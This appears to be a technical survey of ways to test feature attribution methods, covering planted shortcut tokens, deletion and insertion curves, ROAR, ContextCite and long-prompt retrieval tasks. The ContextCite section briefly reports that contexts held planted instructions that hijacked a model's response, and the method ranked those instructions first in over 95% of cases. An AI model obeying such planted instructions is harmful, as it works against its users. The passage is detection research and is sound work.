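Researchers can test attribution methods on ordinary trained text classifiers and still know which words decide the output. Bastings and colleagues illustrate the need for such tests with a film review for which four methods explained the same prediction by the same model. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected the model of relying on people's names could not have used these scores to check.

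### Three shortcuts and two checks

Their test plants tokens that never occur in the original data, such as #0 and #1, according to one of three rules.

- **Single token:** #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 or #1 sets the label, but only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first sets the label.

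The two-token rules imitate a real fault. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which the 3 alone means nothing.

To make a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues copy a random text from the dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. These examples enlarge the dataset by 20%, so one training text in six is synthetic. The model must still recognise sentiment or toxicity to classify the rest, which makes the task more realistic than Zhou and colleagues' dry run with random labels. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also insert one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, which discourages the model from relying on that token alone.

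Two checks establish that the model uses the shortcut. A model trained on the mixed data should be close to 100% accurate on a test set of purely synthetic texts. A model trained only on the original data should be 50% accurate on the same texts, which shows that the ordinary words do not predict the label. All the models passed, and those trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on the synthetic texts. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

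The checks do not prove that the model needs every planted token. In the token-in-context test, every synthetic text contains the context token, so a model that used only #0 or #1 would also be 100% accurate. A method that ranked only #0 or #1 at the top would then correctly identify the token the model uses, but get a precision of 0.5. Testing the model on texts that contain #0 or #1 without the context token would show whether it needs the context token.

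### The best method for BERT is among the worst for the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues applied each rule to three datasets. SST-2 has film-review excerpts of about 20 tokens, IMDb has full reviews about ten times as long, and the third has Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM on each of the nine combinations of rule and dataset and measured precision at k, with k set to the number of planted tokens (one or two). The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. A random ranking never exceeds 0.10. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts per explanation, and integrated gradients start from a mask token for BERT and from a vector of zeros for the LSTM.

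| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
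| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

For BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of the nine datasets. The other two datasets, where its precision was 0.96 and 0.87, both contain full-length reviews. On the dataset with 0.87 precision, the mean rank still rounded to 2, the best possible value for two tokens, so a missed token was usually just below the top two.

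For the LSTM, the same method found about half of the decisive tokens on each of the six two-token datasets. The LSTM probably used both tokens, at least for toxic comments with a context token. On those comments, a version of LIME that deletes words had a precision of 0.96 and a mean rank of 2, compared with 0.54 and 26 for the gradient norm. LIME scores words by how the output changes, so the LSTM must have responded to both tokens. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer, but they did not test this.

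Gradient times input was perfect for the LSTM on single tokens but fell to 0.35 on full reviews with a context token. Its mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 for a random order. Tests on single tokens alone would not have revealed this failure. The method ranks tokens by signed score, so it probably gave one of the two tokens a negative score and placed it near the bottom.

All these figures come from one training run per model. Attention in Zhou and colleagues' LSTMs varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 0.99 and 0.5 recurs across datasets, so it is harder to explain by chance.

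### Settings can matter as much as the method

The gradient does well on BERT only when its values for each token are combined with a norm. Each token is represented by 768 numbers, and when the gradient is averaged over them with its signs kept, precision is between 0.34 and 0.46. This average measures how the output would change if all 768 numbers rose by the same small amount. Replacing one word with another does not change them all equally, so the average can be close to zero for a word that strongly affects the output. The norm measures how strongly the output could respond to a small change in the most influential direction. It does not show whether a word raises or lowers the output, so some researchers consider it unsuitable, but a developer looking for an unknown shortcut first needs to locate it.

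Pezeshkpour and colleagues found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the signed average. This can be only part of the reason, because the averaged gradient found 41% of the planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' own test.

Precision alone can also make the average look better than it is. For the LSTM and the ordered pair in toxic comments, the average had slightly higher precision than the norm (0.60 against 0.56) but a worse mean rank (21 against 13).

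For integrated gradients, the choice of reference input matters most. Here is its precision for BERT on single tokens with three references. The mask token stands in for hidden words in BERT's original training, and the padding token fills up short texts.

| Reference input | SST-2 | IMDb | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
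| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The padding token is the best reference on SST-2 and the worst on the other two datasets. With the vector of zeros as the reference, the results match gradient times input to two decimals on all nine datasets, so following the path from the reference did not improve them. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Explaining the predicted probability instead of the raw output score lowered precision on toxic comments from 0.69 to 0.27 with the mask token as the reference.

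LIME's precision depends on how many altered texts it uses. For BERT and the ordered pair in full reviews, precision was 0.44 with 100 altered texts, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. For a review of about 200 tokens, LIME must estimate about 200 weights, and 100 outputs are too few to determine them. Precision also depends on which token replaces the hidden words. On SST-2 with a context token, it was 0.88 when the unknown-word token replaced them and 0.62 when the mask token did. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT saw the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, while learning the task.

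Newer language models make it harder to choose a reference. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows an example where integrated gradients from a vector of zeros assign too much influence to the early tokens and obscure "Columbia", the word that decides the output. Inputs near the start of the path are almost indistinguishable from the zero vector, and the model never saw such inputs in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask token is a meaningful reference for diffusion language models, because they learn by restoring masked tokens throughout a text. Models that only predict the next token have no equivalent. The argument is plausible, but BERT also learned from masked tokens, and its results with the mask token as the reference ranged from 0.47 to 0.99.

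### Joining sentences from different classes

Planting tokens requires retraining the model. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, avoid this by joining two or four texts from different classes, such as a positive and a negative film review, and asking an attribution method to explain one class. Evidence for the positive class should then lie in the positive review, and evidence against it in the negative one. After dividing each sentence's scores by its length, they compute

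TextFocus = (positive scores in target sentences + |negative scores| in other sentences) / sum of all |scores|

Suppose the positive scores add up to 3 and the negative scores to −1 in the target sentence, and to 1 and −3 in the other sentence. TextFocus is then (3 + 3) / 8 = 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Integrated gradients scored 0.92 on SST-2, 0.83 on IMDb and 0.94 on tweets expressing six emotions. LIME scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. Scores were all close to 0.5 for gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the reference and the input.

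Mariotti and colleagues used the signed average of the gradient, so its poor result here does not contradict its success on BERT. The gradient's norm could not do well in this test either, because it has no negative scores. If both sentences influence the output equally, each gets half of the attribution and TextFocus is 0.5, even if the method finds exactly the right words.

Integrated gradients did much better here than with planted tokens. One possible reason is that Mariotti and colleagues used the unknown-word token as the reference, which Bastings and colleagues did not try with integrated gradients on BERT. Mariotti and colleagues also kept adding steps until the scores summed to within 1% of the difference in output between the text and the reference. However, they chose the reference by its score on the same test, so these are best-case results.

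The test is also much easier than finding one or two words, because half of the sentences belong to the target class. A method could score 0.9 by highlighting the wrong words within sentences of that class. The ground truth is also uncertain because, as Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge, a positive review can contain criticism. They use only sentences that the model classifies correctly, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

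### Ordinary words and newer models

The results above are historical, since BERT is an old model with only about 109 million parameters. They also come from tests that use artificial tokens, #0 and #1. A method that highlights any unusual token will do well on these tests, even if the model doesn't use that token.

Pronouns are a more natural choice. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, which differ only in words such as "she" and "her", and trains BERT to tell the versions apart. It scores methods by mass accuracy, which suits the task because a method can still get a full score if the model uses only "she". Scores improved when more of BERT's layers were retrained, especially the layer that turns tokens into numbers, so they depend on the model as well as the method. When a method gives weight to other words,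 it may be wrong, or BERT may be using associations between gender and social roles that it learned earlier.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used actors' names and controlled for unusual words. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on film reviews in which one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

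They then put either that actor's name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and checked whether the attribution scores distinguished the two. LIME and their own method both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method identifies the attention heads that push the output towards a label and traces the effect back to the tokens. It needs one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. But the test compares the actor's name only with random names, so a method could pass it and still rank ten other words of the review above the actor's name.

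Tests on larger models report less about individual words. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) includes Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters. On a dataset with distracting tokens, gradient and attention methods had negative alignment scores, while the paper's new method scored at least 4.2. This suggests that the older methods struggle, but the scores are not precision values, so they cannot be compared with BERT's 0.99. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) removes tokens from prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Several methods were competitive when one short span decided the answer, but they did worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

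Some recent work again compares explanations with human marks. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) compared LIME's top three words on SST-2 with the words people had marked. The F1 was 0.35, about as good as the best of thirteen existing methods for BERT. On the same dataset, LIME found a planted token 98% of the time. Scores against human marks are ambiguous, including this low F1, which is why Sarpong and Commey value the planted-token test.

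Shortcuts that arise naturally could provide a better ground truth, if researchers can confirm that the model uses them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose patterns, such as the word "never", and keeps those that predict a label in the training data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's probability for that label falls. Of ten patterns in a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a close relative, used six. For sentiment, the same procedure found no pattern that the classifiers used. A pattern in the data therefore needs to be tested on the particular model before it can safely serve as ground truth. *UNMASK* did not score attribution methods, but its confirmed patterns would make a good test set.

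### Inserted and deleted signals

In all of these tests, the decisive word is present in the text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) also examines what happens when a word disappears. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored internal features of GPT-2 Small rather than words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to translate the model's internal numbers into 32,768 features, most of them zero for any one text. They trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from these features and applied SHAP to it.

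Xie and Al-Moubayed either appended a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They treated the features whose values changed as the ground truth. SHAP separated these from randomly chosen features with an AUROC of 0.79 after insertions but only 0.52 after deletions (chance is 0.5). The deletions did affect the model. Its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction after 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, each too little for SHAP to detect. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry between present and absent watermarks.

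However, the two edits differ in position as well as direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed read the features at the last token of each sentence, which is where the appended clause ends, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. Inserting the clause at the beginning would show how much of the gap is due to distance from that token.

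## What can be measured when there is no ground truth?

For most models in use, nobody knows which inputs determined an output, so researchers rely on deletion tests, which remove the features an attribution method scores highest and measure how the output changes. Sarpong and Commey consider it an advantage that these tests need no annotation, but the results depend on what researchers replace the removed features with.

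### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues use two such tests in ERASER. Let m(x) be the probability of the model's original answer for the full text x, and let S be the selected tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without S)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(S alone)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model loses confidence without the selected tokens, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, meaning that the model keeps nearly the same confidence when given only those tokens. If the probability of "toxic" is 0.9 for the full comment, 0.3 without the selected tokens and 0.8 with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

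The two scores can contradict each other. The table shows both scores for the comment "You are a stupid idiot" under the two moderation models, one of which flags a comment if it contains either insult (OR) and the other only if it contains both (AND).

| Selection | OR: comprehensiveness | OR: sufficiency | AND: comprehensiveness | AND: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 0 (worst) | 0 (perfect) | 1 (perfect) | 1 (worst) |
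| "stupid", "idiot" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "You", "are", "a" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the OR model, "stupid" has the same comprehensiveness as three irrelevant words, because "idiot" still triggers the answer when "stupid" is removed. Only sufficiency distinguishes them. In the AND model, comprehensiveness distinguishes them and sufficiency does not. A bad score on one measure is therefore weak evidence against an explanation unless the other score is also bad.

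Selecting the whole comment would give perfect comprehensiveness and sufficiency in both models, so these scores are only informative when the number of selected tokens is fixed. DeYoung and colleagues either select as many tokens as the average human rationale contains or average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. They also report scores for random selections, because some models lose confidence whichever tokens are removed. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness averaged 0.19, against 0.06 for random tokens, and its sufficiency was 0.09, against 0.33.

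Some methods search for a sufficient set directly. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, adjust a mask over an image until a small visible part preserves the model's output, while blurred and distorted copies of the same image fill the rest. They note that a pixel can strongly affect the output even though the image contains the same information elsewhere. A compact mask needs only one copy of that information, so in text containing both "stupid" and "idiot", it could show the first word and leave out the second.

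### Insertion and deletion curves

Image researchers usually repeat the test at many budgets and draw a curve. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution score.
2. For deletion, start with the original image and turn the highest-ranked pixels black, one group at a time. For insertion, start with a blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order.
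3. Record the probability of the original class after each group.
4. Compute the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average of the recorded probabilities.

Each step deletes or inserts as many pixels as the image is wide, so a 224 by 224 image takes 224 steps. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early, leaving a small area under it, and the insertion curve rise early, leaving a large area. Recent papers such as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) call these areas RISE, after the 2018 paper that introduced them.

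Insertion and deletion are different tests, although they look like the same test run in opposite directions. Inserting the top k pixels produces the same image as deleting all the others, if the filler is the same, so insertion from the top of the ranking matches deletion from the bottom, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) derives that the two areas add up to 1, but its formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked features first. The usual deletion test removes the highest-ranked features first, so it gives information that the insertion test does not. If a ranking puts both insults first, the five-word comment has an insertion area of 1.0 and a deletion area of 0.2 in the OR model, and 0.8 and 0 in the AND model. The ranking is perfect in both cases, so the best achievable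 area depends on the model.

### Why the area can hide the top of the ranking

When few inputs matter, the informative part of a deletion curve is its beginning, up to about as many features as a person would check. The area under the curve gives equal weight to every budget (the number of features deleted), so in a 1,000-token prompt, the first 10 budgets get 1% of the weight.

Suppose 10 tokens decide the answer and deleting each one lowers the output by a tenth. The table compares a perfect ranking with one that puts 50 irrelevant tokens first. The last column averages comprehensiveness over DeYoung and colleagues' five budgets, which are 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 tokens here.

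| Where the 10 decisive tokens rank | Deletion area, all 1,000 budgets | Deletion area, first 20 budgets | Comprehensiveness at 10 | Comprehensiveness, five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.005 | 0.225 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 51 to 60 | 0.055 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Random order, on average | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The second ranking looks almost perfect over the whole curve, as it did with AUROC, but it is no better than chance over the first 20 budgets. The five budgets are a compromise, because three of them are at or below 10% of the text.

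*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) states that the order of a few top tokens dominates the area. Those tokens determine where the curve drops, but a drop that comes 50 tokens late changes the area by only 0.05, which is easy to miss in an average over many prompts.

Replacing many tokens at each step can hide the start of the curve. *DeltaTrace* (2026) tests explanations of Qwen3-8B, a language model that writes out its reasoning, by replacing the highest-ranked tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps. If the steps are equal, a 1,000-token prompt has 50 tokens replaced before the first measurement. A ranking that puts the decisive tokens in places 41 to 50 would then get the same result as one that puts them first.

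Even with small steps, a deletion curve that starts flat can mean either that the top-ranked features are irrelevant or that the model has a second copy of the same information. *MCIR* (2026) reports that its own method's curve falls more slowly at first than those of two competitors. The paper concedes that this is weaker evidence of faithfulness and suggests that correlated variables may explain why the curves converge later, but adds that the curves alone cannot identify the reason. Measuring the sufficiency of the top features would help. If they preserve the answer on their own, as "stupid" does in the OR model, redundancy is the more likely explanation.

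Møller and colleagues train a network to produce rankings with a large area under the insertion curve, using randomly drawn budgets because computing the whole curve would take too long. They prove that the best ranking contains the best selection at every budget, provided that the best set of n features is always part of the best set of n + 1. This condition can fail when features act in combination. For example, if one word alone raises the output to 0.6 and two other words raise it to 1 but only together, the best single word is not in the best pair, so no ranking can contain the best selection at both budgets. A method trained this way is designed to do well on the insertion test, so its score there is less informative than that of a method developed independently of the test.

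### Using the size of the scores

Insertion and deletion use only the ranking of the features. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one method scores three features 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 1, 1.1 and 100. Both methods get the same curve, although only the second attributes nearly everything to one feature.

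Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which Walker and colleagues propose, compares the model's output at each step with the share of attribution inserted so far. If pₖ is the output after step k, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and dₖ is the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the features inserted by then, the score is

MAS insertion = average of pₖ − average of |pₖ − dₖ|

For deletion, dₖ is the share that remains, and the second term is added instead of subtracted because lower values are better. Adding the same constant to all attribution scores leaves their order unchanged but makes the two curves agree less, so MAS can penalise a map that spreads low, uniform attribution over the background.

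Walker and colleagues compare two methods of explaining why a network recognised a warplane. A variant of integrated gradients has a larger insertion area than guided backpropagation, 0.992 against 0.975. MAS subtracts a penalty of 0.183 from the first and 0.067 from the second, which reverses the order, to 0.809 and 0.908. Walker and colleagues count this as a correction because the guided backpropagation map is sharper and less noisy. That is a judgement about how the map looks, and nobody knows which pixels the network used.

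MAS also assumes that a feature's attribution should be proportional to the change in output when that feature is added. In the OR model, where only the first insult added changes the output, MAS insertion is 1.0 for a method that gives all the credit to "stupid" and 0.9 for the evenly split Shapley values. But the even split is more informative for someone who wants to know which words could trigger the model.

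*FRInGe* (2026) replaces the insertion curve with its running maximum, so temporary drops in the model's confidence do not lower the score. It also excludes images that fail an eligibility condition. This is fair to all the attribution methods because the condition does not depend on them, but the results cover fewer images than those of the other tests.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

Researchers can remove whole sentences from a language model's input, which leaves it more natural than blacking out pixels leaves an image. In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask which parts of a context, usually sentences, led a model to write a particular statement. They call these parts sources. A source can lead to a statement without supporting it, for example when the model misreads it.

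Their first score measures the effect of removing the k highest-scored sources on the model's original response R:

top-k drop = log p(R | full context) − log p(R | context without the top k sources)

If the probability of the response falls from 0.2 to 0.02, its log-probability drops by log 10, or about 2.3. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use k = 1, 3 and 5, so this score measures the top of the ranking and avoids the problem with the area under a long curve.

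The second, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether the attributions predict how the probability of the response changes when random sets of sources are removed. For each set, the predicted effect is the sum of the attribution scores of the remaining sources. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. It is 1 if the attributions rank all the sets correctly and about 0 if they are unrelated to the probabilities.

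ContextCite, the attribution method in the same paper, learns its scores from such removals, much as LIME does:

1. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability ½.
2. Run the model on each reduced context and record the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a weighted sum better than a probability.
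4. Fit a weighted sum of the sources to these values and use the weights as attribution scores.

For the last step, ContextCite uses LASSO, a regression that penalises nonzero weights. If vᵢ records with ones and zeros which sources subset i contains, and yᵢ is the converted probability, LASSO looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − b − w · vᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

A larger λ makes LASSO set more weights to exactly zero. In one example, ContextCite uses only 32 subsets of a 98-sentence context, too few for ordinary regression to determine 98 weights. LASSO can succeed if only a few weights differ from zero. To check this assumption, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response at least twofold, and found that few sources were relevant even in long contexts.

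The tests of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and the removal of one source at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. When the context contained a planted instruction that hijacked the response, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

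The planted instructions are the more independent evidence. ContextCite has an advantage on the linear datamodeling score, because it fits its weights to random removals and the score tests predictions of random removals. The top-k drop is less closely tied to the fitting procedure, but it has the usual weakness in the OR case. If two sentences state the same fact, removing only one changes little, so the top-1 drop is close to zero even for a correct ranking. ContextCite can still detect both sentences, because they are missing together from about a quarter of its subsets.

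### Inputs the model never saw

Blacking out pixels also makes a photograph unlike the training data, which alone may lower the model's confidence. AttributionLab's handmade network showed how much this effect can distort the tests. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* calls the problem a fundamental limitation of incremental deletion.

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image. It then trains a new model on the altered images, so that the test inputs resemble those it was trained on, and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy counts in the attribution method's favor. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many popular methods did no better than random removal.

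That result is weaker evidence about the explanations than it seems, because the retrained model is not the model being explained. Suppose a network detects cancer only by the timestamp on an X-ray, and a saliency map highlights only the timestamp. If ROAR removes the timestamp from every image and trains a new network, that network can learn the medical signs instead and remain accurate. The saliency map would then be scored as a failure even though it was correct.

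Another cause, identified by Cai and colleagues, is that ROAR removes the features with the highest signed scores, so features with large negative scores stay in the image. These features can be highly informative. If a snout raises the output for "dog" by 1 and the output for "wolf" by 2, it lowers the probability of "dog" and gets a negative score for that class, although it is part of the dog. The snout therefore stays in the image, and the retrained model can use it to recognise dogs.

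They showed the effect with integrated gradients by removing 90% of the features. Ranking by absolute value instead of signed score brought the retrained model's accuracy 6% below that of random removal, as expected if the method had found the relevant features. When they instead kept the highest-scored features and removed the rest, accuracy was over 20% higher than with ROAR's selection, although the altered images looked similar.

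Keeping the top features solves the problem with the timestamp, since a new model can learn from the stamp alone. But a map that highlighted the medical signs would also pass, even though the original model ignored them. Cai and colleagues reduce this risk by retraining only the last layer, so the rest of the original model still processes the images. They use 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, which makes this 100 times faster than full retraining.

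ROAD instead leaves the model unchanged and fills in removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, which makes the images look less damaged. Cai and colleagues object that most attribution methods explain an output relative to a particular reference input. If that reference is black, filling the gaps with neighbouring colours makes a different comparison, so a low score may be due to the mismatch.

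### When the selection gives away the answer

The shape of a mask can reveal the label. Li and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by removing 70% of the pixels from every image in two ways. The first mask removed a disc in the centre, where the object usually is. The second mask removed the centre and a small area at the edge, whose position depended on the class. The original model did poorly on both sets of images. After retraining, accuracy was 66% on the first set and 88% on the second, because the new model had learned to identify the class from the gap's position. ROAR would rate the second mask as the worse explanation, although both remove the object.

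*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) avoids this by training a single extra model on randomly masked inputs and using it to test every method. This model is not trained on masks made by any attribution method, so it cannot learn to infer labels from their shapes. As with ROAR, however, the test uses a different model from the one being explained.

Random masks don't prevent a second kind of label leakage, which comes from hiding evidence against the label. Jethani and colleagues describe a hospital note containing the phrase "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but if the explanation drops "denies" because the word counts against readmission, the remaining text may imply 80%. Jethani and colleagues also prove that a selection made with knowledge of the true label can predict the label better than the full input does. Methods that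 don't use the true label cannot do this on average, but if they explain the model's predicted class, they can still make that class look too certain on individual inputs.

Sufficiency has the same weakness, because it falls below zero when the selection makes the model more confident than the full text does. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, DeYoung and colleagues report a sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME and 0.005 for random tokens. Lower is supposed to be better, so LIME scored very well, even though its selections changed the model's confidence more than random ones did. Using the absolute difference would stop rewarding selections that leave out counter-evidence. Jethani and colleagues go further and recommend attribution methods designed to preserve the probabilities of all classes, so that dropping "denies" would count as an error.

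### Keeping the same amount of text

Soft masking is another attempt to avoid unnatural inputs. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, rather than removing the top k words. Soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) measures how well the kept words preserve the model's output. Soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) measures how much the output changes when high-scoring words are likely to be removed instead. Higher values are better for both measures.

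Huang and Chan found that methods with higher average scores keep more text and so do better on soft sufficiency. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words per review, while DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the plain gradient kept 18 to 21. Random scores reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for the best established method in the comparison.

Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share π of the words. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

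(1 / m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. With α = 2, for example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. Their order stays the same, but their average falls from 0.50 to 0.34. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

After the correction, random scores ranked last for soft sufficiency on both the Llama and the Mistral model, averaged over five datasets. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models. On one of them, three older methods have higher averages if BoolQ is excluded, a dataset where the values are several times larger than elsewhere.

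Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. This range matters least for the sparse case, because a user who reads half of the text has little need for an explanation. Averaging over all values of π also has the same problem as the area under a deletion curve.

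### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues look for counterparts of precision and recall that work on the original model and data. They distrust planted features because a method can exploit the way researchers plant them. To show this, they wrote a dummy method that favors square patches. The dummy method did best in a ROAD test on images with square watermarks and worst on ordinary images.

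Let A be the set of features with a positive attribution score and I the unknown set of features that the model uses. Then

soundness = attribution in A that falls on I / all attribution in A

completeness = predictive information in I that A contains / all predictive information in I

Soundness corresponds to mass accuracy, and completeness is recall weighted by how informative each feature is. Because I is unknown, Li and colleagues estimate both from the model's accuracy on partly visible images, using ROAD's method to fill in the hidden parts.

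Soundness can be estimated by revealing features in batches, from the highest score down, until accuracy reaches a chosen level. A batch that raises accuracy by less than a small threshold counts as useless, and soundness is the share of the revealed attribution that lies in the other batches. Suppose three batches hold 5, 3 and 2 units of attribution, and accuracy rises from 10% to 40% with the first, stays there with the second and reaches 60% with the third. Soundness is then (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Completeness can be compared across methods by removing every feature whose score exceeds a threshold and measuring how far accuracy falls. A larger fall indicates a more complete method. This ranks the methods but doesn't measure the percentage of the information each one found.

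Both estimates assume that higher accuracy means the visible features contain more of the information the model uses. The soundness proof also assumes that sets with equal accuracy contain equal amounts of information, but combinations of features violate this. If every toxic comment contains both insults, the second insult adds no accuracy in the OR model, so its batch counts as useless even though the word is as informative as the first. In the AND model, the first insult adds no accuracy until the second appears, so the first counts as useless instead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's contribution can depend on which others are visible. They reveal features in batches to reduce the error, which helps if both words fall into the same batch. With one or two decisive words among hundreds, a batch large enough to include both may also contain many irrelevant words, and soundness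 would then count all of their attribution as correct.

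## Do the methods find the decisive passage in a long prompt?

Researchers can test an attribution method on a language model by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking a question that only that sentence answers. The tokens of the hidden sentence are the ground truth. The usual score is recall, the share of these tokens that the method ranks in the top 10% of the prompt's tokens. A random ranking would score 10% on average.

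### Needles, chains and multi-hop questions

Most of the tasks come from *RULER* (2024), a benchmark that measures how well language models use long texts. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), Pan, Liu and colleagues adapted three kinds of task to test attribution methods.

The prompts in the needle-in-a-haystack tasks are essays by the programmer Paul Graham with inserted sentences of the form "The special magic number for X is Y". The multi-query versions ask for the numbers of two, four or eight different keys X. The multi-value versions give one key two, four or eight numbers and ask for all of them. The ground truth includes every inserted sentence that answers the question.

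The variable-tracking task scatters assignments such as X1 = V and X2 = X1 through filler text, and the model has to follow a value along the chain. The ground truth contains every assignment in that chain, and one version adds parallel chains as distractors. The third kind of task uses HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several encyclopedia paragraphs, and hides those paragraphs among irrelevant ones.

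Pan and colleagues ran the tasks on Qwen3-8B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. They kept only the examples it answered correctly, since a model that answers wrongly may not have used the hidden sentence. That left 66 HotpotQA examples, and they drew 100 for each of the other tasks. The prompts in the main comparison have 1,024 tokens, which is about two pages. *RULER* tests models on 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods perform on very long prompts.

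### Why a model's reasoning hides the evidence

Once a reasoning model has written down the number for X, it can copy that number from its reasoning when it answers. An attribution method that explains only the answer will then attribute it mostly to the reasoning. In a small pilot on variable tracking, Pan and colleagues found that reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. Recall was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first.

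The lost credit cannot by itself explain the lower recall, because Pan and colleagues rank only the prompt tokens, and dividing every prompt token's score by ten would not change the order. The order must have become less informative. That is plausible if the answer depends on the prompt mainly through the notes, because the small direct scores left on the prompt may then reflect little more than wording and format.

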